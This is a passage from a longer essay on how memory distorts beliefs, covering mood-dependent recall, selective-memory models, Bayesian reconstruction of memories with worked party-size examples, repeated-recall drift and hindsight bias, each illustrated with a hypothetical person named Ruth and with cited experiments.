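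People sometimes recall events that don't match their mood. Eich and colleagues describe a study in which students asked for a salient event from their high-school years mostly recalled pleasant events on gloomy days and unpleasant ones on sunny days, even though they felt happier when it was sunny. People may sometimes use pleasant memories to cheer themselves up. Faul and LaBar (2023) discuss this "mood repair" in *Mood-congruent memory revisited*, along with the more usual tendency to recall memories that match a mood. They reviewed studies that induced moods in healthy people, and they think mood can begin to influence memory well before recall. A sad person may pay more attention to sad things, store them better and also search memory in a way that favours them.

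Mood can affect the content of memories too. In an experiment described by Faul and LaBar, which used lists like those in the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task, frightened people tended to falsely recall words related to fear that weren't on the lists, and angry people words related to anger. But the experimenters had induced these moods before people studied the lists. In *Arousal—But Not Valence—Reduces False Memories at Retrieval*, Mirandola and Toffalini (2016) showed people photographs of everyday sequences of events, then induced moods just before the memory test. People in both good and bad moods made fewer false identifications than people in a neutral mood. The difference apparently depended on how aroused they were, and little on whether the mood was pleasant. So mood at the time of recall seems more likely to bias which memories people retrieve than to add details that fit the mood.

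### Reasoning from a biased sample

Biased recall can mislead someone even if every memory is accurate. Suppose Ruth has been on ten good holidays and ten bad ones, and that in a low mood she recalls each bad holiday with probability 0.6 and each good one with probability 0.3. On average, she will then recall six bad holidays and three good ones. If she treats these memories as a representative sample, she will conclude that her holidays go badly twice as often as they go well.

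If she knows the recall rates, she can divide them out:

bad holidays: 6 / 0.6 = 10

good holidays: 3 / 0.3 = 10

This gives her the correct ratio of 1 to 1. On a given day she might recall five bad holidays and four good ones, so her corrected estimate would still vary, but it would no longer be biased towards bad holidays.

Conditionalization works with a biased memory as long as the person uses likelihoods that allow for the bias. Ruth's evidence is that these nine holidays came to mind, so she has to ask how probable that is under each hypothesis about her holidays, given how she recalls things in a low mood. If half of her holidays were bad, two-thirds of the ones she recalls should be bad, so recalling six bad ones and three good ones gives her no reason to think that most were bad.

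Ruth needs to know the ratio between her recall rates for good and bad holidays. Without it, she might know that eleven holidays are missing and still conclude 2 to 1, because she assumes that she forgets both kinds equally often. She can't get the ratio from memory alone, since she would have to count the holidays she has forgotten. A diary or a complete set of photographs would let her check. She would then no longer need her memory for those holidays, but she could apply what she learned about her recall to other parts of her life.

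Even then, the rates might not carry over from holidays to weddings, or from a mildly low mood to a very low one. Mood in the period after an event might also matter, judging by the title of *Mood During Consolidation Retroactively Biases Memory for Past Emotional Events*. And a correction in the wrong direction is worse than none. Suppose Ruth is unknowingly cheering herself up, so the rates are reversed and she recalls three bad holidays and six good ones. If she divides by the rates she expects, she gets five bad and twenty good. The ratio of good to bad holidays in her sample was already too high by a factor of two, and the correction makes it too high by a factor of four.

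Ruth can't simply decide to set her mood aside either. In another of the misinformation experiments, Forgas and colleagues told some people to disregard and control their feelings. The instruction made them more cautious in their answers overall, but mood affected their memory just as much. Changing how she searches might help more. Fiedler and Stroehm found that people in a positive mood showed mood-congruent recall of unrelated photographs, but not of photographs that fell into categories. Ruth might therefore do better to go through her holidays year by year than to wait and see which ones occur to her.

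### Where beliefs settle

More holidays will give Ruth more to remember, but they may never correct the error, as *Selective-Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) shows. In its economic model, a person repeatedly makes a choice and observes the outcome. Each time, they form their beliefs afresh from the past experiences they happen to recall, and they treat these as the only ones that occurred. They don't know that they are more likely to recall some experiences than others.

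If the person's behaviour settles down, their beliefs concentrate on whatever hypothesis best fits a distorted version of the truth. Write p\*(y) for the true probability of an outcome y, m(y) for the probability of recalling an experience with that outcome, and p(y) for the probability that a hypothesis gives to y. In the simplest case, the favoured hypothesis is the one for which the sum of m(y) p\*(y) log p(y) over all outcomes is greatest. If Ruth starts out open to every possible proportion of bad holidays, this is the proportion she would find among the holidays she recalls:

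(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 2/3

As her holidays accumulate, she becomes more certain that two-thirds of them are bad. The recall rates affect this conclusion only through their ratio, so if she recalled every holiday half as often, she would reach the same conclusion more slowly.

Fudenberg and colleagues apply this to people's opinions of themselves. Someone who passes half of the IQ tests they take, and who remembers every pass but only 80 percent of the failures, comes to believe that they pass with probability 5/9. The mistake can also spread to beliefs about other people. Suppose this person shares a project equally with a coworker and remembers its successes and failures without bias. Because they overrate their own ability by 1/18, they have to underrate the coworker's by the same amount to account for how often the project fails.

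Some evidence suggests that people do forget in this way. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Zimmermann in which participants took an IQ test and were told how they had done compared with others. Everyone could recall this feedback immediately afterwards. A month later, those who had received bad news were roughly 20 percent more likely to say they couldn't recall it, though they had financial reasons to give a different answer.

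In the model, selective recall does no lasting damage if it depends only on the circumstances in which a person made a choice and not on how the choice turned out. Mood-dependent memory meets this condition when the mood came before the choice. If Ruth was already low when she set off on certain holidays, and being low now reminds her of those, she gets a fair sample of how holidays go when she sets off low. But a bad holiday can also make her low, and then what she recalls depends on the outcome. Mood-congruent memory never meets the condition, because it always depends on how the choice turned out.

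The model also allows recall to vary with present circumstances. If Ruth's recall rates are reversed when she is cheerful, her credence that the next holiday will be bad tends towards 2/3 on low days and 1/3 on cheerful ones. She will keep moving between these figures however many holidays she takes, often without learning anything new about holidays in between. That violates conditionalization more plainly than a constant bias, which would at least leave her with a steady credence.

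Recall can make credences fluctuate even when it favours no particular experiences. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2026), in *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, consider someone who is equally likely to recall any past experience but recalls only a few at a time, however many they have had. If Ruth has been on many holidays, half of them bad, and she recalls three, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all three are of the same kind. Her beliefs and choices therefore stay random in the long run. She would seem to an observer to like holidays one week and dislike them the next, even though her tastes had not changed. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this kind of memory can reproduce any pattern of choice that economists have explained by randomly changing tastes. The randomness fades as people recall more experiences at a time, whereas selective memory can mislead even someone who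 recalls thousands.

In both models, people work out a belief from remembered events each time they need it, like the Bayesian in Pruss's example who keeps a book of observations. If Ruth had instead updated her credence after each holiday and kept the result, it wouldn't matter which holidays she recalled today. There is some evidence that settled opinions resist mood. Forgas's affect infusion model, which Eich and colleagues describe, predicts that mood has little influence when people retrieve a judgement they have already made, and more when they have to construct one. In an experiment by Sedikides, people in happy, sad or neutral moods judged how well descriptions fitted them. Mood affected their judgements about peripheral traits, which they had to think about, but not about the traits most central to how they saw themselves. Ruth has probably thought much less about whether Daniel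 quarrelled with the groom than about what sort of person she is, so her mood is likely to affect her opinion of the quarrel more than her opinion of herself.

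## Recall as a Bayesian estimate, made once and made repeatedly

Mood and suggestion can shift a person's memory differently from day to day. Background expectations are usually a steadier influence, and a group of mathematical models treats their effect on recall as good reasoning. In these models, recall uses Bayes' theorem to combine an imprecise trace of an event with rough knowledge of what such events are like. A reconstructed memory might then be a better starting point for Ruth than the trace alone. But she could also make a new kind of error by applying the same expectations again to a memory that already contains them.

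### Combining a trace with expectations

Suppose Ruth is trying to remember how many people came to a party in June. Parties among her friends usually have about 20 guests, with a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds of them have between 16 and 24. Her memory trace of this party suggests 30. Such traces scatter around the true number with a standard deviation of 2.

If both kinds of variation follow the bell-shaped normal, or Gaussian, distribution, the best estimate is a weighted average:

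estimate = k × trace + (1 − k) × expected value

k = 1 / (1 + trace variance / expectation variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it is 4 for the trace and 16 for the expectations. That makes k = 1 / (1 + 4/16) = 0.8, and the estimate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28.

The weight k measures how much Ruth relies on her trace. If the trace had faded until its standard deviation was 4, k would be 0.5 and she would recall 25 guests. If the parties she knew varied more in size, with a standard deviation of 8, k would be about 0.94 and she would recall 29.4. With the original values, the variance of her estimate is k times the trace variance, or 3.2, which is a standard deviation of about 1.8.

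Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea (2000) called this the category adjustment model. They had people reproduce the fatness of drawn fish, the greyness of squares and the length of lines, and varied the range of examples each group saw. In tasks like these, people tend to remember large examples as smaller than they were and small ones as larger.

Hemmer and Steyvers tested the idea on familiar things. They showed 25 students pictures of fruits, vegetables and abstract shapes for two seconds each, then had them reset each picture to its remembered size with a slider. The remembered sizes shifted towards both the average for the category and the usual size of the particular object. If a large strawberry and a small apple were the same size on the screen, the students would tend to remember the apple as bigger.

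Students remembered sizes as closer to the average than they were. The difference from the average shrank by about 12 percent for fruits, 19 percent for vegetables and 42 percent for abstract shapes. (In the party example, it shrinks by 20 percent in Ruth's memory.) The result for shapes is surprising because the students knew least about them, so the basic formula implies that expectations should have affected these memories least. Hemmer and Steyvers suggest that people also store unfamiliar things less precisely, which lowers k. If so, Ruth's memory of an unfamiliar kind of event may depend heavily on expectations that she has little basis for.

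### Why the bias lowers average error

Ruth has good reason to settle on 28 when her trace is 30. Parties of 28 are more common in her circle than parties of 32, so a trace of 30 is more likely to overstate a smaller party than to understate a larger one. Across all the times her trace is 30, the true number averages 28.

If Ruth relied on her traces alone, her average squared error would be 4. Combining them with her expectations reduces it to 3.2, although it doesn't help with every party. For a party that really had T guests, her expected squared error is:

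0.8² × 4 + 0.2² × (T − 20)² = 2.56 + 0.04 × (T − 20)²

This is below 4 when T is between 14 and 26, which covers about 87 percent of parties. For a party that really had 30 guests it is 6.56, so she would have done better to use the trace alone. The method makes her memory of ordinary events more accurate and her memory of unusual ones less accurate.

It also depends on her expectations being roughly right. If she is wrong about the average size of these parties by more than about 4.5 guests, she will do worse overall than if she had ignored her expectations.

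Steyvers and Hemmer (2012), in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments*, show that good expectations alone can produce many correct answers on a memory test. They asked people to list what they would expect to find in a kitchen, an office and three other kinds of scene, then scored the lists as if they were memories of particular photographs. The first object on each list was in the photograph 85 percent of the time. After 16 guesses, more than 55 percent were correct. People who had seen the photographs did better, averaging about 90 percent accuracy by the time they chose to stop.

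In 1981, Brewer and Treyens had people wait in an office from which they had removed the books, and 30 percent later recalled seeing books there. Expectations misled them because the experimenters had made the office untypical. In Steyvers and Hemmer's unaltered scenes, people were wrong about 9 percent of the expected objects they named and 18 percent of the unexpected ones. Expectations could still mislead people in these scenes, and 19 percent recalled a tablecloth in a dining room that happened not to have one.

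Researchers still disagree about whether people combine traces with expectations in exactly this way. Duffy and Smith (2017), in *On the Category Adjustment Model*, repeated the line-length experiment with 41 people, who each reproduced 192 lines. Huttenlocher and colleagues had averaged their data over many trials, which can make a pull towards the last few lines look like a pull towards the average of all the lines. Duffy and Smith looked at individual judgements and found that people leaned towards recent lines, with no sign that they had learned the overall distribution and were using it. A later paper, *Central tendency biases must be accounted for*, describes the debate as ongoing.

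Both influences may be real. Destefano, Vul and Brady, in *Influences of prior knowledge and recent history on visual working memory*, found that people's memories of colours depended on long-standing biases and, to a large extent, on the colour they had seen just before. If Ruth's memory leans towards the average of all the parties she has known, the pull will barely change from month to month. If it leans towards the last few, a big party in October may make her remember more guests at the one in June.

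### Unusual events

The basic formula implies that the further an event lies from the average, the more the memory of it shifts. If Ruth's trace recorded 50 guests, she would recall 44, a shift of six. That seems too large, since people tend to remember a party of 50 as exceptional.

Experiments support this suspicion. *Towards a Generalized Bayesian Model of Reconstructive Memory* (Xu, Hemmer and Zhang, 2024) notes that in some of Huttenlocher and colleagues' own results, the bias stopped growing or even shrank at the extremes. It also discusses a 2021 study by Tompary and Thompson-Schill, in which people learned where pictures belonged on a grid. Pictures from the same category, such as birds, were mostly near one another. When people misremembered the location of a typical bird, such as a cardinal, they tended to shift it towards the other birds, but they did this less with an atypical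 bird, such as an ostrich.

Xu and colleagues add a step to the model in which the person, before adjusting a memory, works out whether the thing is a typical member of its category. They represent atypical things as a second category with a very wide spread, so belonging to it gives almost no information about what a thing is like. The final estimate averages the estimates for the two categories, weighted by how probable each category is given the trace.

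Suppose that Ruth at first treats ordinary and unusual parties as equally likely, and that unusual parties also average 20 guests but have a standard deviation of 40.

| Trace | Estimate with one category | Estimate with an added "unusual" category |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| 30 | 28.0 | 29.1 |
| 50 | 44.0 | 49.9 |

At 24 guests, she treats the party as ordinary and adjusts the trace nearly as much as before. At 50, she is almost certain the party was unusual and does not adjust the trace.

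The generalized model reproduces the main patterns in three sets of earlier results. This supports the model less than a successful prediction would, because Xu and colleagues chose the settings for each simulation knowing what it had to match. The one remaining discrepancy is that untypical pictures shifted slightly away from the centre of their category in the simulation but slightly towards it in the experiment. Xu and colleagues think the grid on the screen may have drawn people's answers inwards.

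Another possible explanation is that unusual things leave better traces. *A Toaster in the Bathroom* describes evidence that people remember out-of-place objects more accurately if the location is highly surprising, apparently because those objects get more attention. In the formula, this would lower the trace variance and raise k. Under both explanations, expectations should distort memories of surprising events less, but the second applies only if the person noticed the surprise at the time. Ruth may have noticed that the party was huge, but if Daniel's exit from the wedding didn't seem odd to her when it happened, her memory of it wouldn't have this protection.

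Expectations can also affect some parts of a memory more than others. In one study, 85 people and then another 109 learned about cartoon satellites (Tandoc, Dong and Schapiro, 2024, *Object Feature Memory Is Distorted by Category Structure*). Each satellite shared three parts with others of its type and had one unique part, and every part had a colour. People remembered the colours of shared and unique parts about equally well, but when they made mistakes about shared parts, they were more likely to choose a colour closer to the average for that type of satellite. The effect was small, but it suggests that Ruth's expectations about weddings would mostly alter the features that weddings have in common.

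### What the trace leaves out

So far the trace has been a number with noise added, as if Ruth had tried to store everything and partly failed. Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, ask what a memory with limited capacity should try to store. They draw on rate distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how to compress data when some loss is acceptable. A shorter code saves space but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The best code stores only what general knowledge can't fill in later.

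Nagy and colleagues built computer models that learn the regularities in a set of examples, compress each example into a short code, and reconstruct it from that code. They trained one on chess positions. The more positions it had learned from, the more accurately it reconstructed new positions from real games, but extra training helped much less with randomly shuffled pieces. Human players show the same pattern. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, amateurs can replace about five pieces and grandmasters nearly all of them, but the experts lose most of their advantage when the pieces are shuffled.

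A second model, trained on Wikipedia, made the error people make in the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task. After compressing a list of related words, it produced a related word that was not on the list about as often as the words that were. A third model reconstructed drawings that could be either eyeglasses or a dumbbell, and altered them to fit whichever label it was given. These alterations became more common as the researchers increased the compression, much as people's drawings from memory conform more to a label after a longer delay. At the limit of compression, the model retains nothing of the particular drawing and produces a typical pair of eyeglasses.

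A memory can therefore become more typical just because its trace fades. If the standard deviation of Ruth's trace grows from 2 to 4, her estimate falls from 28 to 25 even if she hasn't thought about the party in between. Her uncertainty should also grow, from a standard deviation of 1.8 to 2.8. Both changes are correct responses to having less information.

Some details may come entirely from expectations. *A Model of Semantic Completion in Generative Episodic Memory* (Fayyaz, Altamimi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who paid attention to a water mill but not to the creek beside it. When they recall the mill, they may supply a creek that looks quite different from the real one, without realizing it. In the paper's computer model, a memory keeps only the part of an image that received attention, and a second network fills in the rest with something plausible. For such a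 detail, k is 0. The person would have recalled the same sort of creek whatever the real one looked like, so their memory adds no information about the real creek beyond what they already knew about creeks.

Storing only what current expectations treat as important is risky. Nagy, Orban and Wu, in *Interplay of episodic and semantic memory arises from adaptive compression*, imagine someone learning to use a stovetop coffee pot. They work out which beans and which grind to use, but forget the water temperature because it doesn't seem to matter. One day the coffee tastes terrible because of the water temperature, but they can't check this against earlier attempts because they don't remember how warm the water was. Nagy and colleagues propose that people guard against this by storing surprising episodes in a relatively raw form, so they can reinterpret them if their general picture turns out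 to be wrong.

Ruth could also come to think that parties are much more alike than they are. Suppose she uses her recalled estimates, each of which she has already moved towards 20, to judge how much parties vary. The estimates have a standard deviation of about 3.6, while the parties have one of 4. If she adopts 3.6 as her new expectation, she will adjust her next memories more strongly, and those will vary even less.

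### Counting the same expectations twice

The 28 that Ruth recalls is already a posterior, the result of a Bayesian update that combined the trace with her expectations about parties.

This weakens premise 4 of the sceptic's argument, which says that recall rebuilds a different prior. If Ruth's trace and expectations stay the same, and she combines them in the same way, she will get 28 every time. Reconstruction changes the answer only if its inputs have changed or the process adds noise.

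Some of those changes are desirable. Suppose Ruth learns in October, from other people's guest lists, that parties in her circle average 24 guests, with the same spread as before. With the same trace, she now recalls 28.8 guests in June instead of 28. What she learned is relevant to the number of guests in June, so keeping her answer at 28 would have been a mistake.

The trouble starts if she treats 28 as though it were a fresh trace and combines it with her expectations again:

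0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 20 = 26.4

The estimate has fallen by another 1.6 guests without any new evidence, because she has twice used the fact that parties usually have 20 guests. Her credence that more than 25 people came also falls, from about 0.95 after the first calculation to about 0.78 after the second.

She makes a similar mistake even if she remembers that 28 is more precise than the original trace. If she gives 28 its correct standard deviation of 1.8, the second calculation yields 26.7. She would have got the same result from the original trace if she had had two independent bodies of knowledge about parties, both pointing to 20, but she has only one.

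A person could easily do this without noticing. Ruth might think, "I remember about 28, but that seems like a lot for one of our parties, so it was probably nearer 26." This adjustment would be sensible if 28 were a raw impression. To know whether to make it, she has to know whether the number she remembers already includes it, and she can't tell from the memory itself how much of it is expectation.

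If she did know k and the expected value, she could recover the trace:

(28 − 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 30

This resembles the correction for biased recall of good and bad holidays, and it has the same weakness. If she assumes the wrong k, she will recover the wrong trace. The correction is also impossible when k is 0, because there is no trace of the detail to recover.

Expectations can also be counted twice when people combine their memories. Suppose Daniel was at the party and also remembers 28 guests. If he has the same expectations as Ruth and an independent trace of equal precision, his trace must also have been 30. Combining the two traces with one set of expectations gives an estimate of 28.9, which is higher than either person's memory. If Ruth averages the two memories instead, she gets 28 because she counts their shared expectations twice.

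### Recalling a recollection

Suppose now that the mistake repeats. Each time Ruth recalls the party, her answer replaces the trace, and the next recall starts from that answer with the same imprecision as before. Each recall then multiplies the distance from 20 by 0.8. After n recalls, the average result is:

20 + 10 × 0.8ⁿ

| Recalls | Average number remembered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 28.0 |
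| 2 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 25.1 |
| 5 | 23.3 |
| 10 | 21.1 |

After three recalls, about half of the difference in size between this party and a usual one is gone, and after ten only about 1.1 guests of it remain. The loss is faster if the trace is noisier. With k at 0.5, Ruth's estimate would be down to 21.25 guests after three recalls.

These are averages, and a real sequence would fluctuate around them. In the main model of *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010), a person stores one plausible value, drawn at random from the posterior, and later reproduces it with some further noise. Ruth's memories might then run 30, 27, 29, 24. Over many recalls they settle into a stable distribution with an average of 20. Its variance is the sum of the trace variance and the expectation variance, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.5.

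Ruth's traces of parties in general would have this same distribution, and she would end up with the same range of answers if the original trace had been 12 guests. By the tenth recall, a memory that began at 30 is on average only 1.1 guests higher than one that began at 20, while each varies at random with a standard deviation of about 4.4. Her memory is now nearly worthless as evidence of the party's size, because she would be almost as likely to remember 22 guests whatever that size was.

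Xu and Griffiths prove that this doesn't depend on normal distributions. In each cycle, the person infers from their present memory what the event was probably like, then produces a new memory from that inference. Statisticians use the same two-step procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw examples from a distribution they can't sample directly. Under mild conditions, the starting point eventually stops mattering, and the person draws from their own expectations. This applies to unusual events too, though the process may be extremely slow. With the added category for unusual parties, a memory of 50 guests shifts by less than a tenth of a guest at the first recall.

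In the table, every recall starts from a "trace" with a standard deviation of 2. If Ruth instead carried forward the smaller uncertainty from each calculation, her estimate would fall more slowly, reaching 22.9 after ten recalls, but its standard deviation would shrink to 1.1. She would be practically certain that fewer than 26 people came, even though her only evidence was one trace of 30 and one fact about parties that she had counted ten times.

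### Testing the drift with fish

Bartlett demonstrated such drift early on by passing material from person to person. One participant saw an Egyptian hieroglyph resembling an owl and drew it from memory, the next drew that drawing from memory, and so on, until the owl had become a cat. Xu and Griffiths wanted material they could measure, so they used the width of a drawn fish.

The researchers first gave participants expectations about fish width by teaching them to tell fish-farm fish, whose widths clustered around an average, from ocean fish, whose widths varied much more. The farm fish averaged 3.66 cm wide for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Participants then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted another fish on the screen to match it from memory.

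In the first experiment, each person's answers set the widths of the fish shown to the next person, through 18 people in each group. Both groups started with the same range of widths, and the first person's answers averaged about 4.2 cm in each. By the eighteenth person, the average answer was 3.20 cm in the group trained on narrower fish and 3.68 cm in the other.

The second experiment is more relevant to Ruth, because each person received their own earlier answers. Every participant worked through three chains of 40 trials, one starting with a narrow fish (2.63 cm), one with a medium fish (4.19 cm) and one with a wide fish (5.76 cm). Each later fish in a chain was the participant's previous answer in that chain. Xu and Griffiths shuffled the chains together with 40 unrelated trials so that people would not notice they were seeing their own answers.

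For most participants, the three chains converged after about 20 trials. Xu and Griffiths analysed the remaining trials for 40 of the 46 participants.

| | Trained on narrower fish | Trained on wider fish |
|---|---|---|
| Average width in training | 3.66 cm | 4.72 cm |
| Average answer on the unrelated trials | 3.63 cm | 4.53 cm |
| Average answer in the second half of the chains | 3.32 cm | 4.01 cm |

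The group trained on wider fish ended up with larger estimates, but both groups ended up below the averages they had learned. Xu and Griffiths suspected that people already expected fish to be narrower than those averages, so they ran the task again without any training. The chains of the 28 people they analysed settled at an average of 3.54 cm. Nearly all the chains that began with the narrowest fish moved towards wider ones, so people weren't simply shrinking every fish they saw. The trained groups had apparently combined what they learned in the laboratory with what they already believed about fish.

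The bias was hard to see after one act of recall but obvious after 20 or more. In the unrelated trials, where people reproduced each fish only once, the wider-fish group's average was 0.19 cm below the average in training. In the chains, it was 0.71 cm below.

A fourth experiment tested whether people's answers were only drifting towards a middling value. Participants learned about red fish and blue fish with different average widths. When they could see the colours during the memory task, the answers of 34 out of 35 people fitted two clusters better than one. When all the fish were grey, this was true of 18 out of 34. The drift can therefore follow fairly detailed expectations, though it did so less reliably when people had no cue to the category.

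People's expectations may also differ without any training. Destefano and colleagues used a similar method with colours and found that each person's answers reliably converged, but mostly on different colours from other people's. If Ruth and Daniel both recalled a party often enough for their memories to drift, they might end up disagreeing about it even if their original traces had agreed.

Xu and Griffiths's experiments show what happens when each answer replaces the original, but they can't show that ordinary remembering works this way, because the replacement was built into the procedure. Participants saw their own earlier answer as a new picture, without knowing where it came from, and had no reason to think back to the first fish in the chain. The delays were short, so much of the imprecision may have come from seeing the fish for only half a second. Remembering the width of a cartoon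 fish also involves none of the rich detail of a personal memory.

Xu and Griffiths excluded anyone whose chains did not converge, and anyone who did badly on the training or responded carelessly. The 40 people they analysed therefore converged by definition, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how common convergence is among people in general. They excluded only six people, though, so most of those they tested did converge. The difference between the two groups' final averages is a separate finding from convergence, because chains can converge at any width.

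### What stops the drift

Ruth's memory stays put if she can return to the original trace. However often she recalls the party, she combines 30 with 20 and gets 28. Partial access is enough to stop the memory from drifting all the way. Suppose that each recall starts from the average of the original trace and her last answer:

next answer = 0.8 × (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × last answer) + 0.2 × 20

Her answers then fall from 28 to 27.2 and level off at about 26.7. She still counts her expectations more than once, but the original trace limits how far her answers drift. The evidence on human recall doesn't support the claim that each recall generally replaces the trace, so a pattern like this is more plausible than a steady slide to 20.

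Recall can also slow the drift by strengthening whatever it produces. If Ruth stores her answer of 28 with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2, k rises to 0.98 and her next answer is 27.9. Slowing drift fits the September 11 surveys better than constant drift does, since people's accounts, including their mistakes, largely settled after the first year.

Additional traces help if they are independent. In Hemmer and Steyvers's version of the formula, expectations have less influence as the number of samples from memory grows. Ruth might have four separate impressions of the party's size, from the queue for food, the dancing, the toast and the crowd at the door. If they averaged 30, each with the same imprecision, her estimate would be 29.4. Recalling the queue four times would not have this effect, because all four recollections would share any error in the original impression.

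If Ruth counted the guests and wrote down the total that evening, her later expectations can't alter the written number. If she only wrote down an estimate, it matters whether she recorded her first impression or had already adjusted it for what she expected. If her diary reads "about 28, allowing for the usual size of these things", she can see that she shouldn't make the allowance again. If it just reads "28", the entry won't change, but she could still double-count her expectations every time she consults it.

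## Remembering what one used to believe

In September, Ruth's credence in a quarrel between Daniel and the groom was 0.3, but she didn't write it down. If she tries to recall the figure after hearing in October that Daniel has turned down the groom's invitation, the news may distort her memory. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly under the name of hindsight bias. People show this bias when they learn that something happened and then overestimate how likely they thought it was beforehand, or would have thought it was.

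### Knowing how it turned out

In Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, students read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces in Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Some read only the description. Others also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, which was usually false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they had read that it happened. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points and roughly doubled its odds.

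Such a rise can be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, and putting each one back. After two of each, the probability that the next is blue is 50 percent. If it turns out blue, the urn probably holds more blue balls than one had reason to think, so a blue draw was more likely than it seemed. But this doesn't justify saying one would have put the probability above 50 percent beforehand. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students how each event had ended and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher on average than students who hadn't been told.

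Replications of this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a fairly large effect (d = 0.60), and two later failures.

Ruth's case is different because she is trying to remember an estimate she actually made. Fischhoff and Beyth tested this kind of memory using President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Beforehand, Israeli students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of a visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to give the same probabilities again or, if they had forgotten, the ones they would have given. When students misremembered their figures for events they thought had happened, 67 percent erred mainly upwards if the two questionnaires were two weeks apart, and 84 percent did if they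 were three to six months apart. For events they thought had not happened, only 57 percent erred mainly downwards, which could easily be chance.

Lines fitted to the students' median answers show roughly how large the bias was. An event they had originally put at 40 percent was remembered as about 69 percent if they believed it had happened and about 32 percent if they believed it had not. Two events they had originally put ten points apart were remembered as less than four points apart if they believed both had happened, so their memories had lost much of the information about their earlier opinions.

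When a predicted event doesn't happen, people can also remember believing the prediction less than they did. Sakakibara and Ozono (2026), in *When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan*, surveyed 318 people about a widely publicized prophecy of a disaster on July 5. Two days before the date, they rated their belief in the prophecy at an average of 2.18 on a seven-point scale. Five days after the date, they recalled their earlier belief as 1.89 on average. The shift is small, but few had believed the prophecy to begin with, so their ratings could not have fallen much.

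### Rebuilding a forgotten judgement

*Hindsight bias* (Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2000) explains these errors with a model in which someone who can't retrieve an old judgement makes it again, using what they now know. The model doesn't assume that the outcome alters the memory of the judgement itself. Another paper titled *Hindsight bias* (Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage, 2003) illustrates the model with a man called Peter, who bet that Al Gore would win the 2000 US presidential election and later remembered having picked George W. Bush.

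In the illustration, Peter compares the candidates on one clue at a time, starting with the one he trusts most, and stops at the first that favours either of them. He doesn't know which candidate the economy favours. He thinks Gore lacks charisma but has no opinion of Bush's, and neither man is a sitting president. The last clue favours Gore, who belongs to the party in power, so Peter picks him. Once Bush has won, Peter comes to think he is charismatic. When Peter later tries to reconstruct his choice, he goes through the same clues in the same order, but now stops at charisma and concludes that he picked Bush.

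Hoffrage and colleagues found in two studies that people's knowledge of such clues shifted towards the answer they had been given. The model used the clues a person reported afterwards to predict how their recalled choice would compare with the original, and it was correct in 83.5 percent of cases in one study and 69.5 percent in the other. Helping people retrieve their earlier knowledge reduced the bias. In Hertwig and colleagues' simulations, the bias was about seven times as large for someone who knew 30 percent of the relevant facts as for someone who knew 90 percent, because the outcome filled more gaps in their knowledge. Ruth knows very little about why Daniel left the wedding, so her September opinion should be hard to reconstruct.

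The model covers choices between two options rather than credences, but recalled numerical estimates behave similarly. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding that such estimates shifted even when people had learned the true values only for other things of the same kind. Ruth's recollection might therefore change after she learns how another offended guest behaved.

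### Opinions and feelings that have changed

People also misremember their opinions on questions that no outcome has settled. In a 1973 study by Goethals and Reckman, high-school students discussed whether to bus pupils between schools to achieve racial integration. In each group, someone working for the researchers argued against the view the students shared. The students moved towards that person's position, and when they recalled their original attitudes, their answers were closer to their new attitudes than to the ones they had first reported.

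Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people work out a past attitude by starting from their present one and applying an implicit theory about how much people change on such matters. Ross thought Goethals and Reckman's students had assumed that their attitudes were stable. His account also implies that someone who wrongly assumes they have changed will recall a difference that never existed. If Ruth thinks of herself as slow to suspect people, she might recall a September credence lower than 0.3.

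In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) recruited 128 students who had given firm answers, on a nine-point scale, to the factual question of whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a text that used research to argue for one side, then reported their current belief and tried to recall their first answer. Students whose text contradicted their first answer were more likely to change their minds, and their recollections leaned towards their new beliefs. In a second experiment, which The Journalist's Resource summarizes, recollections were closer to the new beliefs than to the original ones.

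Wolfe and Williams chose people with strong initial answers, and such answers tend to be milder the second time, whatever happens in between. But this would affect both groups of readers, and the text's effect on how accurately people remembered their earlier beliefs depended on how much it had changed those beliefs.

Recalled feelings show a similar pattern. In Levine (1997), *Reconstructing memory for emotions*, 227 supporters of Ross Perot described how they felt when he abruptly withdrew from the 1992 US presidential race. Perot later re-entered the race, and after the election 147 of them recalled those feelings. Supporters who now thought well of him overestimated how hopeful they had been and underestimated their anger. Those who had turned against him underestimated their earlier hope but not their anger.

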